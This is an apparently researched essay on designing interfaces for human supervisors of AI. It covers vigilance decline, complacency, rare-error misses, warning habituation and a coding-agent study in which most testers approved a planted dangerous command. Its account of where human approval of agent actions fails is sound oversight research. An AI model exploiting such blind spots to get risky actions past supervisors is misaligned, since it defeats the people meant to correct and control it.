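# Designing oversight interfaces for human supervisors with limited effort

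## Supervisors, checks and the effort they take

An oversight interface is the part of an AI system through which a person sees what the system has produced, or is about to do, and decides whether to accept it. Examples include a chat window that prints sources beside an answer and a box in which an agent asks permission to delete a folder. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, running commands and editing files as it goes. The person who decides is the *supervisor*, who may be a paid rater, a software engineer, a radiologist or an ordinary user. The law sometimes requires a supervisor, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the supervisor's job into monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when something needs correcting. They include available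 time among the organisational conditions for doing the job well.

AI systems produce text, code and actions faster than people can review them, so supervisors check some of the output closely and skim or skip the rest. Designers who accept this ask how a system should present its claims, uncertainty and evidence so that short checks catch the errors that matter.

### Three settings

Companies train language models partly on human judgements. A rater reads one or more outputs and says which is better, or whether an answer is right, and training moves the model towards what raters approved. A rater's mistake therefore affects more than the answer being judged. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies AI risks, lists limited attention among the reasons why raters introduce systematic error into the training signal. In *Towards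 Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied 35,613 such judgements, made by 416 paid raters on 3,957 items. Raters saw one item at a time and rated their confidence in each judgement on a five-point scale. Some items were factual questions, and others asked whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive.

Approving an agent's actions is a different job because the work is still going on. The supervisor is usually the user, who has their own goal. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that this user must also judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and foresee its possible consequences. To answer one permission request well, the user needs to know the plan, what the agent has done so far and what the command will do. As the requests keep coming, users stop paying close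 attention to what they approve, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Slow answers can also hold up the work, since agents may sit idle while they wait for a review, as the forum post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* notes. Someone running hundreds of agents cannot read every request, and *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) frames the problem as deciding which agents deserve scrutiny.

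A supervisor who accepts finished work receives it all at once, whether it is a report, a data analysis or several thousand lines of code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They also examined public code changes from 224 organisations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor increased the amount of code they submitted by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the others. Bodkin and colleagues call these figures only suggestive. Fewer comments need not mean less care, since AI-written code may contain fewer small faults. The share of changes without detected AI use that received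 any human review held at about 80%.

### The terms

A *check* is anything a supervisor does to find out whether an output or action is wrong, such as opening the source that an answer cites. The *effort a check takes* is the time and mental work it requires, such as three minutes of finding the passage and comparing it with the claim. A supervisor's *effort budget* is the total time and attention they have for checking, such as the hour a rater has for a batch of answers.

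A *miss* is an error that the supervisor accepts, such as when an engineer approves a command that wipes a live database, believing it to be a test copy. A *false alarm* is a warning about, or a rejection of, something correct, such as refusing to let an agent delete a folder of downloaded packages that it can restore at any time. The two seldom do equal harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) studied automatic guards that decide which of an agent's actions a person should see. It set penalties of 1 point for stopping a safe action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval and 50 for letting through one that nobody should have allowed. Turan chose those numbers rather than measuring them, and with a different ratio, a different guard would score best.

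Both words also assume that somebody can tell a right decision from a wrong one. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different temperaments and label the same 125 agent actions. The cautious persona marked 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. Because the reviewers were simulated, these figures are weak evidence of how far people would disagree, but whether an approval counts as a miss can depend on whose tolerance for risk sets the standard. This is less of a problem for factual claims.

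The *base rate* is the share of items that are wrong before anyone checks. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the language model Sonnet answered 65.3% of the items correctly, so the base rate was 34.7%. This is high by design, because the team kept only datasets on which models did poorly. AISI describes the opposite extreme, in which an auditor has to stay alert for rare failures in a stream of agent activity that is nearly all fine.

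*Overreliance* is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Shi and colleagues showed some raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without Sonnet's confidence. On Liar's Bench, a set of items about deception, Sonnet's top candidate was sometimes wrong when another candidate was right. In those cases, only 11% of the responses that chose a listed candidate chose the right one. *Underreliance* is rejecting an AI system's output when it is right. Across the whole set of items, the most common answer among three raters with the same help was wrong on about 16% of the questions that Sonnet got right working alone. This is a rough measure of underreliance because the raters did not always see the answer Sonnet gave when working alone.

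When a supervisor lets an error through, the error is a miss and the supervisor's conduct is overreliance. Counting only misses would reward a supervisor who rejects everything. Gaube and colleagues call the goal *appropriate reliance*, meaning that people intervene on erroneous outputs and trust the system where it works well.

### Where the idea comes from

In a 1971 essay on the design of organisations, Herbert Simon treated attention as the scarce resource. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes the essay at length. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon held that most of the cost of information falls on its recipients, and suggested that friends include their reading time when working out what their newspaper cost them. He concluded that a new information system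 relieves an organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out, and that it should aim to cut the time a manager must spend receiving information. By that standard, an agent that displays every step it took is a poor assistant, however open it looks. Simon (1997) made the same case in *The future of information systems*, arguing that improvement now lay in conserving attention for the information most relevant to the decision.

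Engineers encountered the problem in power plants and cockpits, where computers had taken over direct control of the machinery and left operators to set goals, watch and step in. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) define *supervisory control* as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Checking an AI system's output is mostly monitoring and diagnosing.

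An early study, *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972), defined a process supervisor as a person who decides when to sample a process and how to set its controls. In its experiment, participants tried to predict a randomly varying signal, and their score combined a penalty for sampling with the size of their errors. Compared with the optimal strategy, participants avoided long intervals between samples even when long intervals would have scored better. They looked too often, whereas the usual worry with AI agents is that supervisors look too little. The task was unusually simple, with a single signal and an explicit penalty for sampling, but the result is a reason not to assume that supervisors always err towards looking too little.

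AI safety researchers call this idea *scalable oversight*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) introduces it with the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot's training would reward whatever a person would approve after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training run, so the trainers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, which match the real aim imperfectly. The paper proposes making better use of a "limited oversight budget" by combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones.

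Later definitions moved the emphasis from quantity to difficulty. Bodkin and colleagues quote a 2022 definition by Bowman and co-authors, which concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *Amplified oversight* is a near synonym. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says it should enable a person to give feedback as good as they would give if they understood all of the AI system's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. In practice, this means using AI to help people evaluate AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) argues that using AI to improve a human rater's reasoning is fundamentally a problem of human-computer interaction.

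Having too much AI output to review and having output that is too hard to understand are problems that need different remedies. An expert could find the faults in most of the code that agents write today if given a free week, but not in ten minutes. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to exceed what people can oversee long before its difficulty exceeds what experts can understand.

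Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, place effort among several human limits. They name five bottlenecks that hold human supervision back:

- judgements that are biased and shift with the context
- values that differ from person to person and are in dispute
- limited attention and throughput (the amount of work a person can get through)
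- a weak grasp of what would have happened otherwise
- too little expertise to verify the work

A better interface helps most directly with supervisors' limited attention and throughput. It may also ease a shortage of expertise when well-chosen evidence lets a non-expert test a claim, but it will not settle disputes about values.

### A hundred claims in an hour

Suppose an AI system gives a supervisor a report containing 100 factual claims, 10 of which are wrong. The supervisor has 60 minutes to check it. Fully checking one claim takes 3 minutes, and a full check of a wrong claim reveals the error 9 times in 10. Nothing shows which claims are doubtful, so the supervisor picks claims to check at random and accepts the rest.

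The hour pays for 20 checks. On average 2 of those 20 claims are wrong, and the supervisor finds 1.8 of them. In symbols, with *B* for the effort budget, *c* for the cost of a check, *p* for the share of wrong claims among those checked and *d* for the chance that a check reveals an error:

errors caught = (*B* / *c*) × *p* × *d* = (60 / 3) × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8

On average, the supervisor misses the other 8.2 errors. Eight of these are among the 80 claims that nobody opened, and only 0.2 come from checks that failed, so checking more carefully would catch almost no additional errors. If the supervisor strikes out the errors found, an hour's work reduces the share of wrong claims in the report only from 10% to about 8.4%. In about one session in eight, the supervisor catches no errors at all. Checking every claim would take five hours and catch 9 of the 10 errors.

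In some respects, the example makes supervision easier than it is in practice. Its supervisor never tires or raises a false alarm, and all errors are equally easy to find and equally harmful.

### The argument in four premises

The case for designing interfaces around limited effort rests on four premises.

1. Supervisors have limited effort, and its quality falls as they spend it.
2. People check when checking seems worth its cost.
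3. Presentation can lower that cost without hiding errors.
4. Designers can steer effort to the errors that matter.

If all four hold, a supervisor will catch more of the important errors in the same amount of time. Easier checks and better choices about what to check each help separately, so the argument can still hold in a weaker form if one of them fails.

Few people dispute that effort has limits. A further claim is that its quality falls as attention declines over a long session, so *d* shrinks and the twentieth check is worth less than the first. How steeply it falls is an empirical question. Turan's model has a reviewer who is perfect up to a fixed number of reviews and then declines linearly to a floor, a shape Turan presents as an assumption.

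The second premise is that supervisors choose whether to skip a check, based on a rough sense of how much effort it would take and what it might find. If so, they will do more checks when checks take less effort. If they skip checks out of habit, or because it doesn't occur to them that the answer could be wrong, they won't use a quicker check. The participants in Sheridan and Rouse's experiment knew nothing of AI, but they too departed from the best strategy in a consistent direction, and an interface designed for supervisors who calculate perfectly would have served them badly.

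More can go wrong with the third premise. A quicker check usually covers less, so *c* and *d* tend to fall together. The important measure is their ratio, *d* / *c*, which is the chance of exposing an error per minute spent. Even a good ratio can mislead, because it averages over all kinds of error. A glance at the office floor will reveal spilled coffee but not a mess pushed under the rug, even if repeated ten times. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers who oversee coding agents treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Like the glance, these checks take little effort but miss whole classes of fault, so an interface that encouraged them would make checking easier while hiding errors.

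Steering effort, the fourth premise, means raising *p*, so that the 20 claims the supervisor opens contain more than their share of wrong ones. It also means weighing errors by the harm they do. Suppose only 2 of the 10 wrong claims would cause real damage. On average, random checking catches 0.36 of these claims per session, and it misses both in two sessions out of three. To do better, someone has to rank the claims before the supervisor sees them, using information about where the errors are. The AI system's own confidence is the obvious source, but if the system is confident in its worst mistakes, ranking the least confident claims first will put those mistakes at the bottom of the list, where the supervisor won't open them.

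## Why people's checking gets worse over time

The supervisor in the hundred-claims example has a 9 in 10 chance of exposing a wrong claim, whether it is the first claim opened or the twentieth. Few real supervisors could keep that up. Attention declines over long sessions, which often involve other conditions that make checking worse: a system that has been right so far, rare errors, and warnings that look the same every time. These causes usually occur together at work, but psychologists have studied their effects separately by changing one condition at a time. Separating them matters because they need different remedies. A rest may help a tired supervisor, but it won't change the expectations of one who has learned that almost everything is fine.

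### Time on watch

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter, describes how the Royal Air Force asked for help and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory. He published his first results in 1948.

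In Mackworth's Clock Test, participants watched a pointer move around a blank white face one step a second and had to report each time it skipped a step. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 skips every 20 minutes, or about one in a hundred movements. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Accuracy fell by about 10% over the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. The participants who took the break recovered completely. In later studies with other tasks, at least half of the eventual loss came within the first 15 minutes.

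A fall in the number of signals caught can have more than one cause. Signal detection theory, which researchers brought to this problem in the early 1960s, separates how well people can tell signals from everything else (*sensitivity*, or *d′*) from how much evidence they want before they report one (the *criterion*). Both come from the hit rate, which is the share of signals caught, and the false-alarm rate. With *z* for the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations:

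*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

People with a higher criterion are more cautious about reporting, so they make more misses and fewer false alarms. In two 1963 experiments on what changes during a watch, Broadbent and Gregory found growing caution, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found falling sensitivity. *Vigilance and Target Detection* attributes the decline in detection mostly to caution and limits real losses of sensitivity to very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast pace. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, also considers a simpler possibility, that people sometimes look away or think about something else. Someone who isn't attending reports nothing, which is hard to distinguish in averaged results from caution combined with lost sensitivity.

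When uneventful items come faster, people catch fewer signals and their detection rate falls more steeply over time, even if the share of signals stays the same. An agent that asks for approval four times a minute may therefore get worse decisions than one that asks once a minute, with the same total number of requests.

Reviewing code or a report is much less monotonous than watching a pointer, so a code reviewer may not become less attentive after half an hour. In several experiments, observers watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, though they missed a lot throughout.

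### Automation that usually works

An operator whose equipment finds faults automatically has less reason to look for them. Aviation researchers call the resulting inattention *complacency*. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested for it with 24 adults on a simplified flight simulator. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the main ones at a set level. Meanwhile, an automatic system monitored four gauges and corrected the faults it detected. The participants knew it was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

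Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In the constant-reliability group, the automation caught 14 of them in every block for half the participants and 9 in every block for the other half. In the variable-reliability group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. On average, both groups had the same number of faults left to find.

The group with constant automation and the group with varying automation were about equally good at catching the faults that the automation missed in the first block. In every later block, the varying group caught significantly more of them. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. In the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the automation off, and the constant group improved but still didn't catch up.

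Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that the gap began after about 20 minutes. When participants had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. In these experiments, participants became complacent only when they had other work to do. Someone who approves an agent's actions while trying to get a job done is usually in that situation.

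Participants whose automation missed 7 faults in every block were no more watchful than those whose automation missed 2. This suggests that people stopped looking because the automation performed consistently, rather than because it performed well, as is commonly thought, though an experiment with 24 people can easily fail to detect a moderate difference. Parasuraman and his team also suggested, but did not test, that complacency could hold back performance after a total failure even if the automation had worked at least 99% of the time.

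### Errors that seldom occur

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 study in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for target objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. Cutting the share of bags that held a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

Experts also miss more at work when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of cancers in the workload rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers. They missed 12% of the cancers,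 compared with 30% in the clinic. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, 7 were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

The settings differed in more than rarity, since no patient's treatment depended on the laboratory readings. That should have made the radiologists more careful in the clinic, yet they did worse there. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), though chance could explain that gap. Applying the formulas above to the pooled figures gives a criterion that rises from about −0.28 in the laboratory to 0.16 in the clinic and a *d′* that falls from about 1.8 to 1.4. Most of the extra misses seem to come from a greater reluctance to call a case positive, but some may come from the lower *d′*.

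Across many studies, people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people's criterion, the amount of evidence they need before reporting a target, rose by 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large shift. Their sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other items, did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, which suggests the true effect may be smaller. The shift was also larger when participants learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In some tasks without feedback, people drift the other way and start to count borderline items as targets.

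Detection also depends on how rare each *kind* of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A code reviewer who sees careless variable names every day and a leaked password once a year could likewise stay good at finding the first and become bad at finding the second, with little change in the overall error count.

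Boredom may be part of the reason. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. Once they accounted for mind wandering, target rarity added little to their predictions of who would miss a target, though they still concluded that rarity probably has some direct effect. They varied rarity but not mind wandering, so their data cannot establish that mind wandering caused the misses. Their participants also got no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found that rarity has less effect without it.

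### Warnings that look the same

*Habituation* is a weakening response to something repeated, and it can happen even if every warning is justified. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they saw computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and partly recovered overnight. In a separate field experiment, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance while giving the same kind of information. A change in appearance would not be expected to relieve tiredness, so this result points to repetition itself as a cause.

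False alarms are a different problem, because people are partly right to ignore them. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common reason people neglect automated aids, and they blame designers who set alarm thresholds without considering the base rate. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, 5 of them dangerous, and a detector flags all 5 along with 5% of the safe ones. The supervisor sees about 55 warnings, of which about 50 are false. If the interface instead asks permission for every command, 995 of the 1,000 requests are for safe ones. Redesigning the warning might reduce habituation, but a supervisor who has learned that warnings are usually wrong needs fewer false ones.

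### One dangerous command in a coding session

All four effects could affect someone who approves an agent's commands, because the session is long, the agent mostly behaves well, dangerous commands are rare and every prompt looks alike. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this situation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can either prompt the user to approve each command or, in auto mode, pass each one to an automated classifier that blocks commands it classifies as harmful.

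Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command, while the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Both stopped 137, only the classifier stopped 800, only the tester stopped 6, and neither stopped 110. Using the testers' decisions as a second check after the classifier would therefore have raised the total only from 937 to 943. A person who saw only the cases the classifier was unsure about might do better, because those prompts would be fewer and more often worth stopping.

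Testers did worse later in the session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Premise 1 predicts this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tired. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked fastest or had tasks that produced more prompts. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to make the switch or how many testers were in the late group.

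Around 83% of testers approved a dangerous command even when it came early in the session. If testers had caught dangerous commands at the early rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, so decline during the session accounts for a small part of the misses. The rest may come from habits that testers brought with them (in real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts), from not recognising the command as dangerous, or from not caring about an environment that wasn't theirs. The experiment can't separate these causes, but breaks and shorter sessions would do little for testers who never read the prompts.

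Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than a developer working on a live product, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. With more than a thousand testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% figure is only about two percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to developers protecting their own work, who would have to do several times better than the testers to come close to the classifier.

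A larger limitation in comparing people with the classifier is that the experiment measured misses but not false alarms. A classifier or tester that blocked every command would have scored 100%. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block by the classifier, but that figure does not separate justified blocks from mistaken ones. The experiment does show that a person's approval, under these conditions, was very weak evidence that a command was safe.

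### Is effort used up?

A supervisor's time is like a budget that each check draws down, since an hour spent on one report is not available for another. Attention fits this description less well. Psychologists have offered at least three explanations for why its quality falls, and these imply different ways to restore it.

The *depletion* account is that mental effort uses up a limited resource that needs rest to recover. It was popular for years because, in experiments, people who had exerted self-control on one task gave up sooner on the next. In 2016, Hagger and colleagues coordinated a repeat of one such experiment in 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants, and found an effect close to zero. This removed much of the reason to believe the depletion account, but the tasks lasted only minutes, so the result doesn't rule out tiredness after hours of checking.

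Kurzban and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, proposed that people become less willing to make an effort, rather than less able. Attention can serve only a few purposes at a time, so using it for one task means giving up others. On their account, the feeling of effort signals how valuable those other uses are and leads people to switch. By this reasoning, a developer who approves a prompt without reading it is still able to read it, but getting back to the code seems more worthwhile.

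Checking may also get worse through *learning*, even when people are neither tired nor reluctant. Every safe item is evidence that errors are rare, and a person who expects few errors will look less hard and want more proof before reporting one. Evans and colleagues point out that this is often sensible, but it becomes a problem when the rare case is a cancer or a wiped database.

In their simplest forms, the accounts make these predictions:

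| Account | Breaks | Incentives | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Restore performance, and longer breaks restore more | Help little once the supply is low | Don't help, since they add to the work |
| Opportunity cost | Help if they weaken the pull of other activities | Help immediately, without rest | Help if finding one is rewarding |
| Learning | Don't help by themselves | Make people report more, with more false alarms | Help, mainly with errors like those planted |

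Breaks help, which counts against the idea that learning how rare the signals are fully explains the decline. Participants in Mackworth's test recovered completely after a half-hour break, although the skips they were watching for were as rare as before. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Depletion of a mental resource can explain this only if the resource refills very fast. Boredom or a wandering mind more easily explains why a brief change of activity helps.

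The evidence on incentives is mixed. In another of Mackworth's conditions, participants watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. After an hour, they received a call with a message encouraging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply without any rest. Shalev treats the message as a source of motivation, which would favour Kurzban's account over depletion. *The vigilance decrement* counts the call as an interruption and holds that urging people to be attentive had no effect. The experiment can't show which interpretation is right because the call and the encouragement came together.

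*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards than when all earned the same. When reward and rarity had opposing effects, rarity had the stronger influence. The radiologists who missed 30% of cancers already had a strong incentive to find them. One of the researchers on that study writes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have little voluntary control over the effect of rarity and cannot overcome it by reminding themselves that the search is important. Telling supervisors to concentrate is therefore unlikely to be enough.

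The best evidence for the learning account comes from planting errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that added displays that always contained a target to a search where targets were rare. Detection was measured only on the ordinary displays. In one experiment, participants looked for either a T or an O, and one of the two letters made up 80% of the planted targets. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, an increase that chance could explain. Planting worked even when participants got no feedback and couldn't tell the planted displays from the others, which suggests that it worked by making targets seem more common. In a related experiment, eye tracking showed that participants looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often.

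This is consistent with earlier vigilance studies, in which people who began with frequent signals did better later on, even after signals became rare. Depletion predicts neither result, since both groups had at least as much work to do as anyone else.

Inserting extra targets has limited benefit. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that only one helped, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and that it also increased false alarms. Becker's participants raised almost no false alarms, but they were looking for plain letters, a task in which false alarms are unlikely. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no better than having two people screen each image.

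Planted errors can also be used to measure how many errors a supervisor catches, but their effect on attention depends on which real errors they resemble. If a coding tool planted only commands that delete whole directories, its users would probably get better at noticing deletions but no better at noticing a command that sends a password to an outside server. Becker and colleagues recommend telling people immediately when they miss a planted error. Confirming every correct approval as well could do harm, because the supervisor would learn from nearly all of those messages that there had been nothing to find.

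## When a check is worth its cost

A supervisor who skips a check may be tired or inattentive, or may have judged correctly that the check wasn't worth the effort. The second premise in the case for effort-saving interfaces is that people make this judgement at least roughly, so they check more when checking takes less effort or matters more. Testing that premise requires a standard for when a check is worth making.

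Take *p*, *d* and *c* from the hundred-claims example (the chance of an error, the chance that a check exposes it and the cost of the check), and let *L* be the loss if the supervisor accepts a wrong item. A supervisor who accepts the item unchecked expects to lose *p* × *L*. A supervisor who checks it pays *c*, and still suffers the loss when the item is wrong and the check fails, for an expected total of *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is better when this total is the smaller of the two, which simplifies to:

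*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. Suppose a wrong claim in a report takes an hour to fix later, so *L* is 60 minutes, and a 3-minute check catches 90% of errors. If 10% of claims are wrong, a check saves 5.4 minutes on average, which is more than the 3 minutes it takes. If 2% are wrong, it saves only 1.08 minutes, and the supervisor does better to accept the claim unchecked. The check breaks even at an error rate of about 5.6%.

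The rule does not account for false alarms. If checking sometimes leads the supervisor to reject correct work, *c* must also include the expected loss from those rejections. The rule also treats each item separately, but a supervisor with a fixed amount of effort must choose among checks that are all worth doing.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar rule for someone who can either accept an AI system's answer or work the problem out alone. With *P*(AI) and *P*(human) for each one's chance of being right, a rational person accepts the AI's answer when:

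*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(human) − effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

If solving the problem takes 3 minutes and a right answer is worth 60 minutes more than a wrong one, the last term is 0.05. A person who would be right 90% of the time should accept answers from an AI that is right 86% of the time. Some overreliance is therefore rational, even for someone who knows exactly how accurate the AI is.

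### What an interface can change

An interface can lower *c* by putting the relevant passage of a source next to each claim. If that cuts a check from 3 minutes to 1, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above about 1.9%, so it is worthwhile for the claims with a 2% chance of being wrong. An interface can also raise *d* by showing evidence that looks different when the work is wrong. For example, a list of the files that a command would delete makes a mistaken deletion easier to spot than the command alone does.

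An interface can show where errors are likely, though it can't change how often the AI system is wrong. If 2 claims in 100 are wrong and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, a 3-minute check of any claim takes more time than it saves on average. If the interface can reliably flag 10 claims that include both errors, each flagged claim has a 20% chance of being wrong, and checking one saves 10.8 minutes on average.

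Reducing *L* makes checks less necessary. If an undo button cuts the loss from an error to 3 minutes, a 3-minute check can't save more time than it takes, so a supervisor can sensibly skip it.

People act on their beliefs about these quantities, and those beliefs may be wrong. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. That is sensible only if the AI is rarely wrong when it is confident.

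### Five studies with mazes

By the early 2020s, several experiments had found that explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong AI answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suspected that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online, varying how much effort checking took and the reward for being right.

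Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. In some conditions, it also explained its answer by showing the path to that exit. The experimenters made every wrong path cross a wall, so anyone who followed the path closely could see the mistake.

The first study (340 people) varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, people accepted more of the AI's wrong answers on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on small ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the AI's path made no reliable difference at either size, although the team had expected it to help on medium mazes. On large mazes (50 by 50), which were laborious to solve alone, highlighting reduced overreliance. In an unplanned analysis, it also made people's final answers more accurate.

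The second study changed the format of the explanation. It compared the 170 people from the first study who had seen highlighted paths with 170 new participants, who read the same kind of path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). The written path took more work to check because people had to trace it on the maze. People overrelied more with written directions than with highlighting on both medium and large mazes, and no less than with no explanation.

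The third study made errors more obvious on large mazes. For 16 new participants, the highlighted path stopped where the AI went through a wall, and for another 15, it turned blue from that point on. Nobody who saw the blue path accepted a wrong answer. That result comes from only about 45 decisions, and the blue path marked the error as well as making checking easier. A system that can detect which of its steps is wrong could usually correct the step instead.

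In the fourth study, 114 people earned a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. Highlighting the path helped in this study too.

The fifth study (76 people) measured how much participants valued explanations. They repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. The experimenters adjusted the lower amount after each choice to find the point where participants valued the options equally. Participants would give up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions. On a medium maze, 19 credits were worth about two cents. This shows that people noticed which explanations saved them effort, but it doesn't show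 that they used the saved effort to check more carefully.

The studies are good evidence that effort and reward affect checking, at least when the stakes are a few cents and the explanation always exposes the error. Explanations from real AI systems are less dependable. Vasconcelos and colleagues also caution that their results may not carry over to high-stakes decisions or to open-ended tasks with no single right answer.

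Later studies of language models only partly support the cost account. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared chatbot responses. Overreliance fell when a response included sources, and also when its explanation contained inconsistencies, which are quick to notice, like a maze path that crosses a wall. But explanations in general made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The cost account does not predict this, since an explanation that is hard to check should at worst be useless, as the written directions were. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that few people in such studies inspect the evidence behind the sources, so sources may reduce overreliance without prompting a real check. The chatbot experiment did not vary effort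 and reward separately, so these findings extend the maze studies but do not replicate them.

### Mental shortcuts and forced thinking

A rival account holds that people seldom weigh up individual checks. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) start from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. They argue that people form a general impression of how competent an AI is, then follow or ignore its advice by habit. An explanation adds to that impression even if nobody reads it.

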